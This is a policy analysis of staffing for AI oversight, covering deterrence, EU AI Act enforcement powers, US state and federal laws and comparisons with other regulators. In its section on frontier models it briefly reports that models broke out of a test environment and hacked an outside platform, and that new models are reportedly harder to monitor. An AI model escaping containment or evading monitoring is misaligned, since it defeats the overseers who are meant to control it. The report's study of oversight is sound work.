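### What can replace frequent visits

If firms know the odds and care only about money, a regulator can cut visits and raise fines in proportion without weakening deterrence. A 5% chance of a $20 million fine deters as well as a 50% chance of a $2 million one, and needs far fewer inspectors. This works until the fine reaches its legal limit or exceeds what the firm can pay. After that, only more detection or a different sanction, such as an order to stop, increases deterrence. If a firm would gain more from breaking the rules than it could possibly lose, no number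 of visits will deter it.

One well-targeted visit can replace up to two random visits at OSHA and about three in Gujarat. Targeting helps most when the agency can visit only a small share of firms and can tell which are likely to offend. Publicity about one offender can also replace visits to similar firms, as long as they see the news and expect to suffer if they are named next.

Frequent visits are hardest to replace where one violation could cause a catastrophe. A fine comes after the harm, and a company that expects the disaster to ruin it anyway has little reason to fear the fine. Inspectors therefore have to visit often enough to find the violation before it does harm.

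### Violations the firm does not know about

The deterrence condition assumes that a firm knows it is breaking the rule and can decide to stop. The owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant did not know that water was eating a hole in the lid of its reactor, so a larger fine for the hole could not have persuaded it to make repairs. An AI developer may also not know that its model has a dangerous ability or that a safeguard has stopped working.

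Ignorance of the rules is easier to fix. OSHA enforces hundreds of standards, and Johnson suggests that a press release may work partly by telling managers about a rule or reminding them of it. An inspector can do the same by explaining a rule during a visit.

A penalty can also give a firm a reason to look for violations it doesn't know about. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model unknowingly breaks a rule, and a 50% chance that inspectors would find and penalise the violation. With a $600 million fine, the expected penalty is $30 million, so a $2 million search is worth paying for if it is likely to find any violation. With a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is only $50,000, so the search is not worth paying for. The incentive disappears if the developer is wrongly confident that its model complies, or if the law punishes only violations that a firm knew about.

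Lawmakers can partly solve this problem by requiring firms to test for faults. A firm knows whether it has run a required test, so the threat of a penalty can make it run one. But if the test can't detect a dangerous fault, the model will still be dangerous even though the firm obeyed the rule.

Reducing the remaining faults depends on how many the inspectors find themselves. In the example of the invented inspectorate, 300 of 1,000 sites break a rule and inspectors find 5% of violations in a year. If 200 of the offenders know they are breaking the rule and 100 do not, a large enough penalty could make all 200 comply without extra visits. Inspectors would still find only about five of the other 100 in a year, however large the fine. To find half of them in a year, inspectors would need ten times the overall detection probability, which at a sensitivity of 50% means visiting every site.

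## What is there to inspect in AI, and who inspects it now?

AI regulators have two very different groups to inspect. One is the companies, a few dozen at most, that build the most capable general-purpose models. The other is the AI systems that help employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies make decisions about people, which probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Laws in the European Union and three US states require developers of the most capable models to document their safety work or report serious incidents, but none requires government inspections on a fixed schedule. The EU's main requirements for AI systems used in hiring, credit and similar decisions don't take effect until December 2027.

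### Frontier developers and their models

The number of frontier developers depends on the threshold a law sets. The EU's 2024 AI Act covers every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. A company has extra duties if its model carries "systemic risk", which includes the risk that the model helps someone make a biological weapon or that the developer loses control of it. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

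In August 2026 the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received one, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) also puts the number in the dozens. That number is the closest thing to an official count of general-purpose model providers, though the Commission may have left out some small ones. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, so the number of frontier developers is probably well below 30.

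New York's law applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The likely candidates are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, although some may not have trained a model large enough to count. A few Chinese companies could also qualify if they offer their models in New York. A reasonable estimate is 5 to 15 companies. New York opened registration in November, so the state should soon have a list to replace this estimate. California has had a similar law for longer, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treats which companies to cover as a decision the state must make.

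The number of models is less certain. If 5 to 15 developers each keep three to five frontier models in use, there are between 15 and 75. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, but the Commission doesn't seem to have done so yet. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that they will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Commission can also designate models it learns about in other ways, but the list will depend mainly on companies reporting themselves, much as OSHA's target lists depended on employers' own injury figures.

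A list of released models would also leave out what companies do before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that enforcement was unclear in this case because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. To cover such tests, a regulator would have to inspect developers' internal work, and the number of models on the market is a poor guide to how much of that work there is.

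### AI systems in regulated uses

The AI Act classes a system as "high-risk" if companies or governments use it for certain sensitive purposes, such as deciding whom to hire or who gets credit, or if it is a safety component of certain products. There is no official count of these systems. In the United States, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2025. That is one field in one country, so the EU probably has at least thousands of high-risk systems across all uses, and tens of thousands is plausible. Article 49 of the Act requires providers to register most high-risk systems outside regulated products in a database, but there will be no usable count until they comply.

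A count of products also understates the work, because one hiring tool may have thousands of users, each with its own data and settings. The Act places duties on "deployers", the organisations that use a system, as well as on the company that made it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that from 2 December 2027, some deployers must assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it, and send the results to a national authority. If 5,000 systems each had 20 deployers with this duty, the authorities would receive 100,000 assessments. Counting uses instead of products could therefore change the estimated workload more than any error in the number of products.

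### What the EU can check

The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Office gained three main powers on 2 August 2026, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as a sequence of steps:

| Power | When the AI Office can use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | At any time | Demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other compliance records |
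| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel | Test the model, appoint outside experts and obtain access to source code |
| Request measures (Article 93) | When it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk | Require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million instead of 3% of turnover. According to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. It has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

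These are strong powers, but the AI Office can choose how often to use them. MSHA must inspect each underground mine four times a year, whereas nothing in these three articles requires the AI Office to evaluate any model. The Commission has said it will pay somewhat more attention to companies that did not sign its voluntary code of practice. They can expect more requests for information, while signatories can expect more trust. Meta was the most prominent large provider outside the code in May 2026, according to Christoph.

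So far the AI Office has mostly worked by requesting information in writing. It sent the first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Mills dates them to 1 September, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported the requests in August, so the later date is probably when the Commission announced them. In November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent incidents, including how many there had been, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

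A regulator that relies on a company's written answers has to trust the company. An open letter from three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argues that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, the letter calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results.

Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still decide for themselves what counts as "safe", which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. The Act doesn't require them to disclose that these were their own choices. An inspector could confirm that a company ran every test it promised without learning that it had stopped testing early. More staff would help only if they could compare one company's choices with another's, as the Federal Reserve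 did for banks in its horizontal reviews.

Providers also have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into line with the rules, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This extra time matters less each month as companies replace those models.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Once the duties apply, somebody must assess each system before it goes on sale. Article 43 of the Act lets the provider do this itself for hiring, credit and most other uses outside regulated products. Some other systems need a "notified body", an independent assessor that a national authority has approved.

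Once a system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can request documents, evaluate it and impose fines, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). Providers assess many systems themselves, so a visit from the authority, which is not guaranteed, would be the first outside check on those systems.

### What US states require

The three state laws in force or about to take effect all regulate frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their common elements as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ more in their provisions for checking what the companies report. The Massachusetts row below describes a proposal.

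| | Status in December 2026 | Outside check on developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State bodies verify what companies disclose |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A new state office receives registrations, quarterly risk assessments and incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
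| Massachusetts, Senate proposal | In negotiation between the two chambers | Independent evaluators test the most capable models |

Ziosi calls California's approach "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, but requires them to publish a framework describing those practices and to report serious incidents. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Companies have had to disclose since January, but verification is harder to set up. Ziosi says California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

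New York requires more reports, and sooner. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and file an assessment of catastrophic risks every quarter, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Five to 15 developers would file 20 to 60 assessments a year. A small office could read them all, but checking their accuracy would take far longer.

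Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). On paper, all of these developers will be audited every year from 2028. The law assigns the work to auditors instead of state inspectors, and there may be too few people qualified to do it.

An audit can mean reading a company's records to see whether it followed its own framework. The Massachusetts Senate's proposal would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). An auditor who only reads records can notice that a test is missing, but can't find a dangerous ability that the company's own tests failed to reveal.

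*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) described the proposal as the strictest set of state safeguards in the country, but it may not become law. The Senate included it in an economic development bill that it passed on 24 July, but the House had already passed its version 148 to 2 without any rules on frontier AI. Negotiators from both chambers have had the bill since 30 July and had not agreed by 3 December. The bill lapses if they don't finish by 5 January 2027.

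The state laws could also be overturned in court. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them, and the White House argues that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American companies. A state that hires inspectors now risks losing the law they would enforce.

### Federal bills

Congress has not yet made frontier developers subject to general inspection. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

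Several members of Congress have proposed binding rules. According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation lasting four weeks would therefore cost a developer at most $7 million. The hypothetical developer that gains $40 million by releasing a model four weeks early would still profit, unless the board counted several violations or found a way to stop the release.

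Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed that developers keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their systems. An inspector could test this ability in a drill, so it is easier to check than a general duty to manage risk. Representative Lori Trahan has a bipartisan bill, but some Democrats and advocacy groups say it would fail to rein in AI companies, according to WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026).

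Like the FRONTIER bill, another federal proposal, these bills will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. That may improve the bills' chances, but the president, who has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax", could still veto them.

### Staff who can compel answers

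Legal powers are of little use without people to exercise them. Some AI oversight bodies can force a company to answer, while others can only do research or test models with the company's agreement:

| Body | Size | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in the AI safety unit | Can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and, through the Commission, impose fines |
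| EU national authorities | About 2,000 authorities, with no total for staff | Can check and fine providers of AI systems, but have no power over general-purpose models as such |
| New York's AI oversight office | First full-time employee announced in September 2026 | Receives mandatory reports, with civil penalties for violations from January 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Budget of about $80 million a year | None, so it depends on companies' cooperation |
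| US centre for AI safety testing | Budget of $10 million a year | None, so it depends on companies' cooperation |

The EU figures come from a written reply that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, gave to a member of the European Parliament before the new powers took effect. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 28 July 2026) gave a lower figure of 36, and the New York Times reported about 40 in late September. The differences are small enough that staff turnover could explain them, and the official figure is the best one to use. Most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

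The Office's growth is harder to determine. On 31 July McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them were additions to the existing staff, the Office would have about 180 people, and the safety unit could have up to 80. But two months later the New York Times counted only about 40 in the unit. The new people may not have arrived by then, or they may work in other units. The 38 could also be the existing safety team, which is about the same size.

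With 40 people and 5 to 15 frontier developers, the safety unit has about three to eight staff per developer. That is at least as many as the NRC's three inspection staff per reactor, but far fewer than the 20 or so examiners the OCC may have for each of the largest banks. The comparison overstates the AI Office's capacity to inspect, because the 40 includes everyone in the unit, whether or not they evaluate models. A developer with several frontier models may also take more work to inspect than one reactor.

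The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus would also make the same Office solely responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission has already designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a separate law on online services. Christoph thinks the Office is significantly under-resourced even for its existing duties, and others have proposed a much larger staff.

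CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* also counts 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights and have some powers under the Act. Many of the 2,000 are existing regulators of particular industries or products, such as Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. They became responsible for AI because it now appears in what they regulate. Even one AI specialist in each authority would make about 2,000 people, but there is no reason to think that most have one.

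CMS doubts that most of these authorities could understand a system's source code, although the law lets them see it when other evidence is not enough. Some countries are concentrating the work in one main regulator, such as Italy's cybersecurity agency or Germany's Federal Network Agency, which would make it easier to build a specialist team. Governments had to name their authorities and a single contact point by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, according to Marcelin.

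New York's office is at an even earlier stage. Its first full-time employee, a deputy director who previously led compliance at an AI security company, started work on implementing the RAISE Act about three months before the law takes effect. The office must also write annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law. The state attorney general has a separate portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development, and those reports could help a very small office decide where to look.

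Fewer than 100 people in the EU and the United States appear to work mainly on checking frontier developers under a law that can compel answers. That count includes the EU's safety unit, the possible new recruits and New York's first hires. California's officials might raise the total somewhat, but it would still be below the roughly 150 resident inspectors the NRC had in 2022.

### Staff who test by agreement

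Britain and the United States have government bodies that test frontier models, but neither body can force a developer to hand over a model. The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In late November 2026, its directors warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain about this (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

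According to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister responded by proposing independent verification of developers' safety work, possibly by experts embedded in their laboratories. Hungary has suggested something similar for the EU. Embedded experts would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors. But the British plan is one of four principles for international talks, and Parliament has not given anyone the power to carry it out.

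The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Department of Commerce. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That would pay for about 23 people at the $440,000 per employee that the OCC and PCAOB spend. CAISSI could have more staff than this if its salaries are lower, or fewer if it spends much of its money on computing.

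CAISI also has problems that a larger budget alone would not solve. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that this will let politicians alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Companies take part voluntarily, so those that dislike its work can stop cooperating.

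The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The centre can't fine anyone, so publication is one of the few ways it can put pressure on a developer. OSHA's press releases improved safety at workplaces its inspectors never visited, but unpublished test results can't have that effect.

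## What staffing have others proposed for AI oversight?

Few people have published a figure for how many staff AI oversight needs, and most of them give no calculation. The main exception is *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares existing regulators and concludes that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI.

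### Scaling from existing regulators

The paper covers nine audit regimes, eight of them American, and uses "audit" broadly to include inspections, monitoring and model evaluations. The researchers estimated how many of each regulator's staff collect or judge evidence, and divided that number by the industry's annual revenue. They then multiplied by the size of the US generative AI industry, which a market-research firm put at $25 billion in 2024:

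**AI audit staff = (regulator's audit staff ÷ industry revenue) × AI industry revenue**

For aviation, the paper attributes 1,822 staff to audits and puts the US commercial aircraft industry's revenue at $63 billion. That is 28.9 people per billion dollars, or 723 for a $25 billion industry, which the paper gives as a range of 600 to 900. The table shows the results for seven regimes, omitting defence contractors, because the staff count was incomplete, and large online platforms, because that regime is European.

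| What the regulator oversees | Audit staff | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry | Share of technical staff | Access to companies' information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% | On demand |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% | On demand |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% | On demand |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% | If it suspects a problem |
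| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% | Limited |
| Radio-frequency devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% | Limited |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% | If it suspects a problem |

The scaled figures range from fewer than 30 people to 2,000, so the number of staff needed depends on which industry AI most resembles. Stein and colleagues think it may resemble the first three, where a failure could do great harm and a few companies dominate the market. Public bodies do much of the auditing themselves in such industries, whereas in the last three they mostly oversee private auditors.

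Their own scores could support more than one staffing level. They rated each industry from 1 to 3 on up to seven factors, including the severity of the risk, the cost of checking companies' claims and the concentration of the market. Company accounts averaged 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous it turns out to be and how the industry develops. Someone who expects the low score could use the same table to justify a staff of a few dozen.

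### How solid the comparisons are

The staff counts are less exact than they look because regulators rarely publish how many people work on audits. The researchers often divided a department's staff equally among its listed tasks instead. For aviation, they counted four-fifths of one-third of a department of 5,140 people. For the power grid, they counted one twenty-fourth of a group of 254, or about 11 people.

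The nuclear figure is the least reliable. The researchers counted 36 people and divided by $0.36 billion, which should give 100 people per billion dollars, but the paper gives 66.67. The correct ratio would raise the scaled estimate to 2,500 people. A larger problem is that the $0.36 billion is an estimate of what nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity, which is far less than their revenue. If the plants sold electricity worth $30 billion a year, using that revenue instead would reduce the scaled estimate to 30 people.

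The figure for company accounts is too low for a different reason. It includes only two people at the SEC who deal with the PCAOB, and leaves out the PCAOB's own inspectors, who number about 500. Adding them would raise the scaled number from almost zero to about 86.

Medical devices and aviation are the better comparisons, because both have large audit staffs and the researchers divided the number of staff by what each industry earns. Scaled to AI, the medical device ratio gives about 160 people and the aviation ratio about 720. Even these estimates differ by a factor of more than four, and a planner would have to decide whether an AI model is more like a medical device or an aircraft.

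The method also leaves out the people who develop audits, since it counts only those who collect or judge evidence. This omission matters more in AI, where many tests are still unstandardised, than in aviation, which has thousands of pages of standards. An AI regulator might therefore need more people than any of the scaled figures suggest.

### Revenue as a yardstick

The $25 billion is already far out of date. Anthropic alone reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing of 2 November. At that rate it would earn $68 billion in a year, 2.7 times the 2024 figure for the whole US industry. Applying the paper's ratios to that one company gives:

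| Comparison | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | At $25 billion | At $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 6.5 | 160 | 440 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 13.6 | 340 | 920 |
| Aviation | 28.9 | 720 | 1,970 |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 66.7 | 1,670 | 4,530 |

The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic's revenue is worldwide while the $25 billion was for the United States. But adding OpenAI, Google and the other developers would raise the numbers further.

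Revenue also changes too fast for a regulator to hire and train staff in proportion to it. Anthropic's was $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. On the aviation ratio, overseeing the company would have taken about 160 auditors then and nearly 2,000 a year later.

There is no reason to think that the work of inspecting Anthropic grew twelvefold. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes about as long when it has ten times as many customers. A model that a developer uses only internally earns nothing directly but may still need inspection, since the incidents of July 2026 happened during testing, before any sale. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the demand for audits does not necessarily grow with the size of the industry, and they call their estimate a first, simplistic one.

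Revenue is more useful for deciding who should pay. A levy of 0.1% on $68 billion would raise $68 million a year, enough for about 155 people if each cost $440,000, as at the OCC and PCAOB. The levy would raise more as the industry's revenue grew, even if the number of staff stayed the same.

### What experts thought an audit would take

Stein and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, which was to ask experts how many people each part of an audit needs. Eleven replied in the first half of 2024. Three worked at AI developers, three in regulators' audit teams, three at non-profits that audit AI and two at universities. They estimated the work required for one new model, or one major update, within one to three years if the risks proved serious. Multiplying their figures for people by their figures for time gives these totals:

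| Part of the audit | Person-months per model |
|---|---|
| How the company manages risk and quality | 1–9 |
| Training data | 3–10 |
| Tests of the model | 47–429 |
| Cybersecurity | 4–9 |
| **Total** | **About 55–460** |

One audit would therefore take between about 5 and 38 staff-years. Four kinds of test account for most of this, each needing 10 to 100 people for a month. In one, specialists probe the model for dangerous knowledge. In another, engineers build tools around the model to draw out hidden abilities. The other two study how people behave when they use the model and how it affects society. Running standard automated benchmarks would need only one to three people for a week.

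Twenty such audits a year would occupy roughly 90 to 760 people, which is consistent with the paper's "hundreds". This is only weak support for the paper's figure, because almost any proposal would fit a range that wide. Adding up all the low estimates and all the high ones also exaggerates the spread, since a real audit would probably need staffing near the low estimate for some parts and near the high estimate for others.

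The upper end depends on guesses about tests that barely existed. The experts estimated that a study of how people interact with a model took fewer than five people for a month in 2024, but forecast that the same task would take 10 to 100. Most of the eleven experts worked for organisations that would carry out audits or undergo them, so they had a stake in the answer. Still, their method starts from the work to be done, as the workload formula does, and a regulator could replace the guesses with timesheet data after its first few audits.

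### The European Commission's figures

The EU has published more staffing figures than any other jurisdiction, but they are based more on budgets than on workloads. The AI Act says only that the AI Office must have "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget process. An opinion piece in the European Business Review says the Commission promised 80 additional staff when negotiators agreed the Act in December 2023, and calls that too few. *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024) reports that by February 2024 the plan was to hire about 100 people. The Commission would pay for them by moving money within an existing digital programme, which member states questioned.

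The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) was the original proposal for the amendment that later postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Its financial statement estimates that the AI Office would need 53 full-time equivalents, 15 from existing staff and 38 new. They would supervise the additional AI systems that the proposal assigned to the Office and set up an EU "sandbox" where companies can test new systems under supervision. The estimate does not cover the Office's existing work on the models themselves.

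The statement doesn't give the number of systems the 53 people would supervise or the time each system would take. It predicts a significant increase in the number of systems and lists that number as something to monitor later. The staff's duties include examining documents and source code, handling complaints and serious incidents, imposing penalties, and assessing some systems before they go on sale. Each person would supervise about nine systems if there were 500 in total, and about 94 if there were 5,000.

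The Commission expected the new tasks to cost €7.7 million in 2027, or about €146,000 for each of the 53 people, well under half of what the OCC and PCAOB spend per person. Forty-eight of them would be contract staff or experts on loan from national governments. The budget for anything besides staff and administration is €500,000 a year, which would not pay for much testing of large models.

McNeil and Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people in July 2026, and these may be the 38 new posts. If so, the posts came with extra duties, and the safety unit may have gained few or no people for its work on frontier models.

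Two units of the AI Office, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, employ a total of 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units during 2027. These could be the same as the 38 Omnibus posts, so adding the two figures could count the same posts twice. The 40 posts alone would bring the two units to about 111 people by the end of 2027.

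Christoph reports that Pour Demain, one of the non-profits behind the open letter on verifying providers' claims, found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is four times the size of the present safety unit and about 45% more than the two units would have at the end of 2027. Christoph doesn't explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160, so the number deserves less weight than an estimate whose basis is known.

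Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also uses the figure of 160, but for the Office's total staff, including people who promote AI or draft policy. The article suggests that even this may be too few. A total staff of 160 is a very different proposal from 160 supervisors of general-purpose models.

Critics of the AI Office often compare it with Britain's AI Security Institute. According to the European Business Review piece, the institute has more than 150 staff, five times as many as the EU had for overseeing advanced AI. But the institute has no rules to enforce, so its size shows how much a government will spend on testing expertise and is little guide to how many enforcement staff a regulator needs.

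### Examiners inside each developer

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a blueprint for governing frontier AI in August 2026. Its three parts are standards for developers, independent checks on them, and transparency. *The Frontier Scenario*, also by the group, describes a year at a fictional company, Unicorn AI, under a law based on the blueprint.

In the story, a permanent team of 10 to 12 examiners works inside the company, modeled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks. The examiners can see internal test results and records of who raised which concern with whom, but they don't run the company or approve its research. Because they are there every day, they notice if a test that used to take six weeks takes two.

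The examiners also check Unicorn's figures. Every quarter the company reports how much of its research it has automated and how much of the automated work a person reviews, and the examiners separately file their own estimates. A large gap between the two would show that one of them is wrong. Comparing the two is an easy way to find out how much a developer leaves out of its reports.

Unicorn is the twelfth company under the law, so teams of this size at all twelve would total 120 to 144 examiners. That excludes the separate federal team that tests the models, whose size the scenario doesn't give. This team tests each new model twice, once before the company uses it internally and again before release. It has 30 days for each test and examines the model without its safeguards, to learn what the model can do if they fail.

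A rough calculation suggests that these testers could outnumber the resident examiners. If each of the 12 companies finished three models a year, there would be 72 evaluations a year, with about six under way at any time. The scenario lists five areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Stein and colleagues assume that testing for a single threat may take up to a dozen people, so each evaluation would need up to 60 people, and six would need up to 360. Counting only the 10 to 12 examiners per developer may therefore leave out most of the staff.

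The scenario is fiction, and the team size is illustrative rather than calculated. A team of 10 to 12 would work about 13,000 to 15,600 productive hours a year at one company. The NRC's total effort per nuclear site was about half that, but the OCC may have around 20 examiners at each of the largest banks. The proposed team is therefore within the range governments already pay for.

### The proposals per developer

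The table divides the staffing in each proposal by the scenario's 12 developers to make the proposals easier to compare. The likely range is 5 to 15 developers.

| Proposal | Total staff | Staff per developer |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, two units at the end of 2027 | About 111 | 9 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, resident examiners only | 120–144 | 10–12 |
| Pour Demain, by 2030 | At least 160 | At least 13 |
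| Stein and colleagues, medical-device ratio | 100–200 | 8–17 |
| Stein and colleagues, aviation ratio | 600–900 | 50–75 |

Four of the five figures come to roughly 10 people per developer, but the staff would do different jobs. The Commission's two units also oversee smaller model providers, the resident examiners don't test models, and the medical-device ratio leaves out the people who develop tests. That ratio also uses the 2024 revenue figure. At Anthropic's 2026 rate of revenue alone, it would give about 37 people per developer. None of the four figures comes from a published count of the work to be done.

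### The case against copying an existing regulator

Proposals often take an existing agency as their model, such as the FDA, which must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. The most basic objection to copying an agency's staffing is that the agency may itself be understaffed. An AI regulator that copied the staffing of the FDA's food inspectors would probably fall behind schedule, as they have. Stein and colleagues describe how regulators work but do not measure whether the regulators' audits succeed.

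A shortage of staff also does more harm when models need approval before release. If the regulator has no deadline, every vacancy lengthens the queue. For the hypothetical developer that earns an extra $10 million for each week it releases a model earlier, a 30-day wait costs about $43 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation would avoid an indefinite wait by letting the company proceed if the testers find nothing in 30 days. With too few testers, however, this rule would protect the developer from delay by releasing models that hadn't been properly tested, which would put the public at risk.

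The FDA and the aviation regulator also rely on standards that took decades to develop. An AI regulator has to develop many of its tests while using them, and a model may have changed by the time a test is ready. An AI regulator would therefore need a larger share of researchers than an established agency, and fewer people who apply a fixed checklist.

Recruitment is another difficulty. Britain exempted its AI institute from much of the usual bureaucracy, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that this let it work like one of the "great startups within government". The institute began with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, and at least two of the Office's staff left to join it in 2025. An agency with civil-service pay and slow hiring might have 200 posts and struggle to fill half of them. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a list of approved outside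 experts whom the regulator can call on quickly, which would help with sudden peaks in work.

These objections apply more to copying an agency's headcount or approval process than to borrowing particular methods. Resident examiners, access to records on demand and fees on industry don't depend on a settled set of tests. Judging how well a company manages its risks, as bank examiners do, is also closer to what an AI inspector would have to do than checking a factory against a rulebook. But an AI regulator that used resident teams would still have to work out how many people its tests need, because bank supervision has no equivalent of testing a model for dangerous abilities.

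## How many inspections and experts would AI oversight take?

The estimate below is an illustration built from the workload formula. Some of its inputs come from the proposals, some from evidence about real evaluations, and some are assumptions. It lists every input, so readers can change any they doubt.

### A base case for frontier developers

The base case combines resident examiners, who watch how a company behaves, with separate teams of evaluators, who test its models. Most of it follows the fictional regime of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which covers five risk areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI that automates AI research, harmful manipulation, and models acting on their own. The base case assigns 12 evaluators to each area, the most that Stein and colleagues assume for a single threat.

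| Input | Base case |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 12 |
| Resident examiners per developer | 11 |
| Major new models per developer per year | 1 |
| Evaluations per model | 2 (before internal use and before release) |
| Risk areas per evaluation | 5 |
| Evaluators per risk area | 12 |
| Length of an evaluation | 1 month |
| Share of an evaluator's year spent on evaluations | 75% |
| Extra staff for management, legal work and support | 40% |

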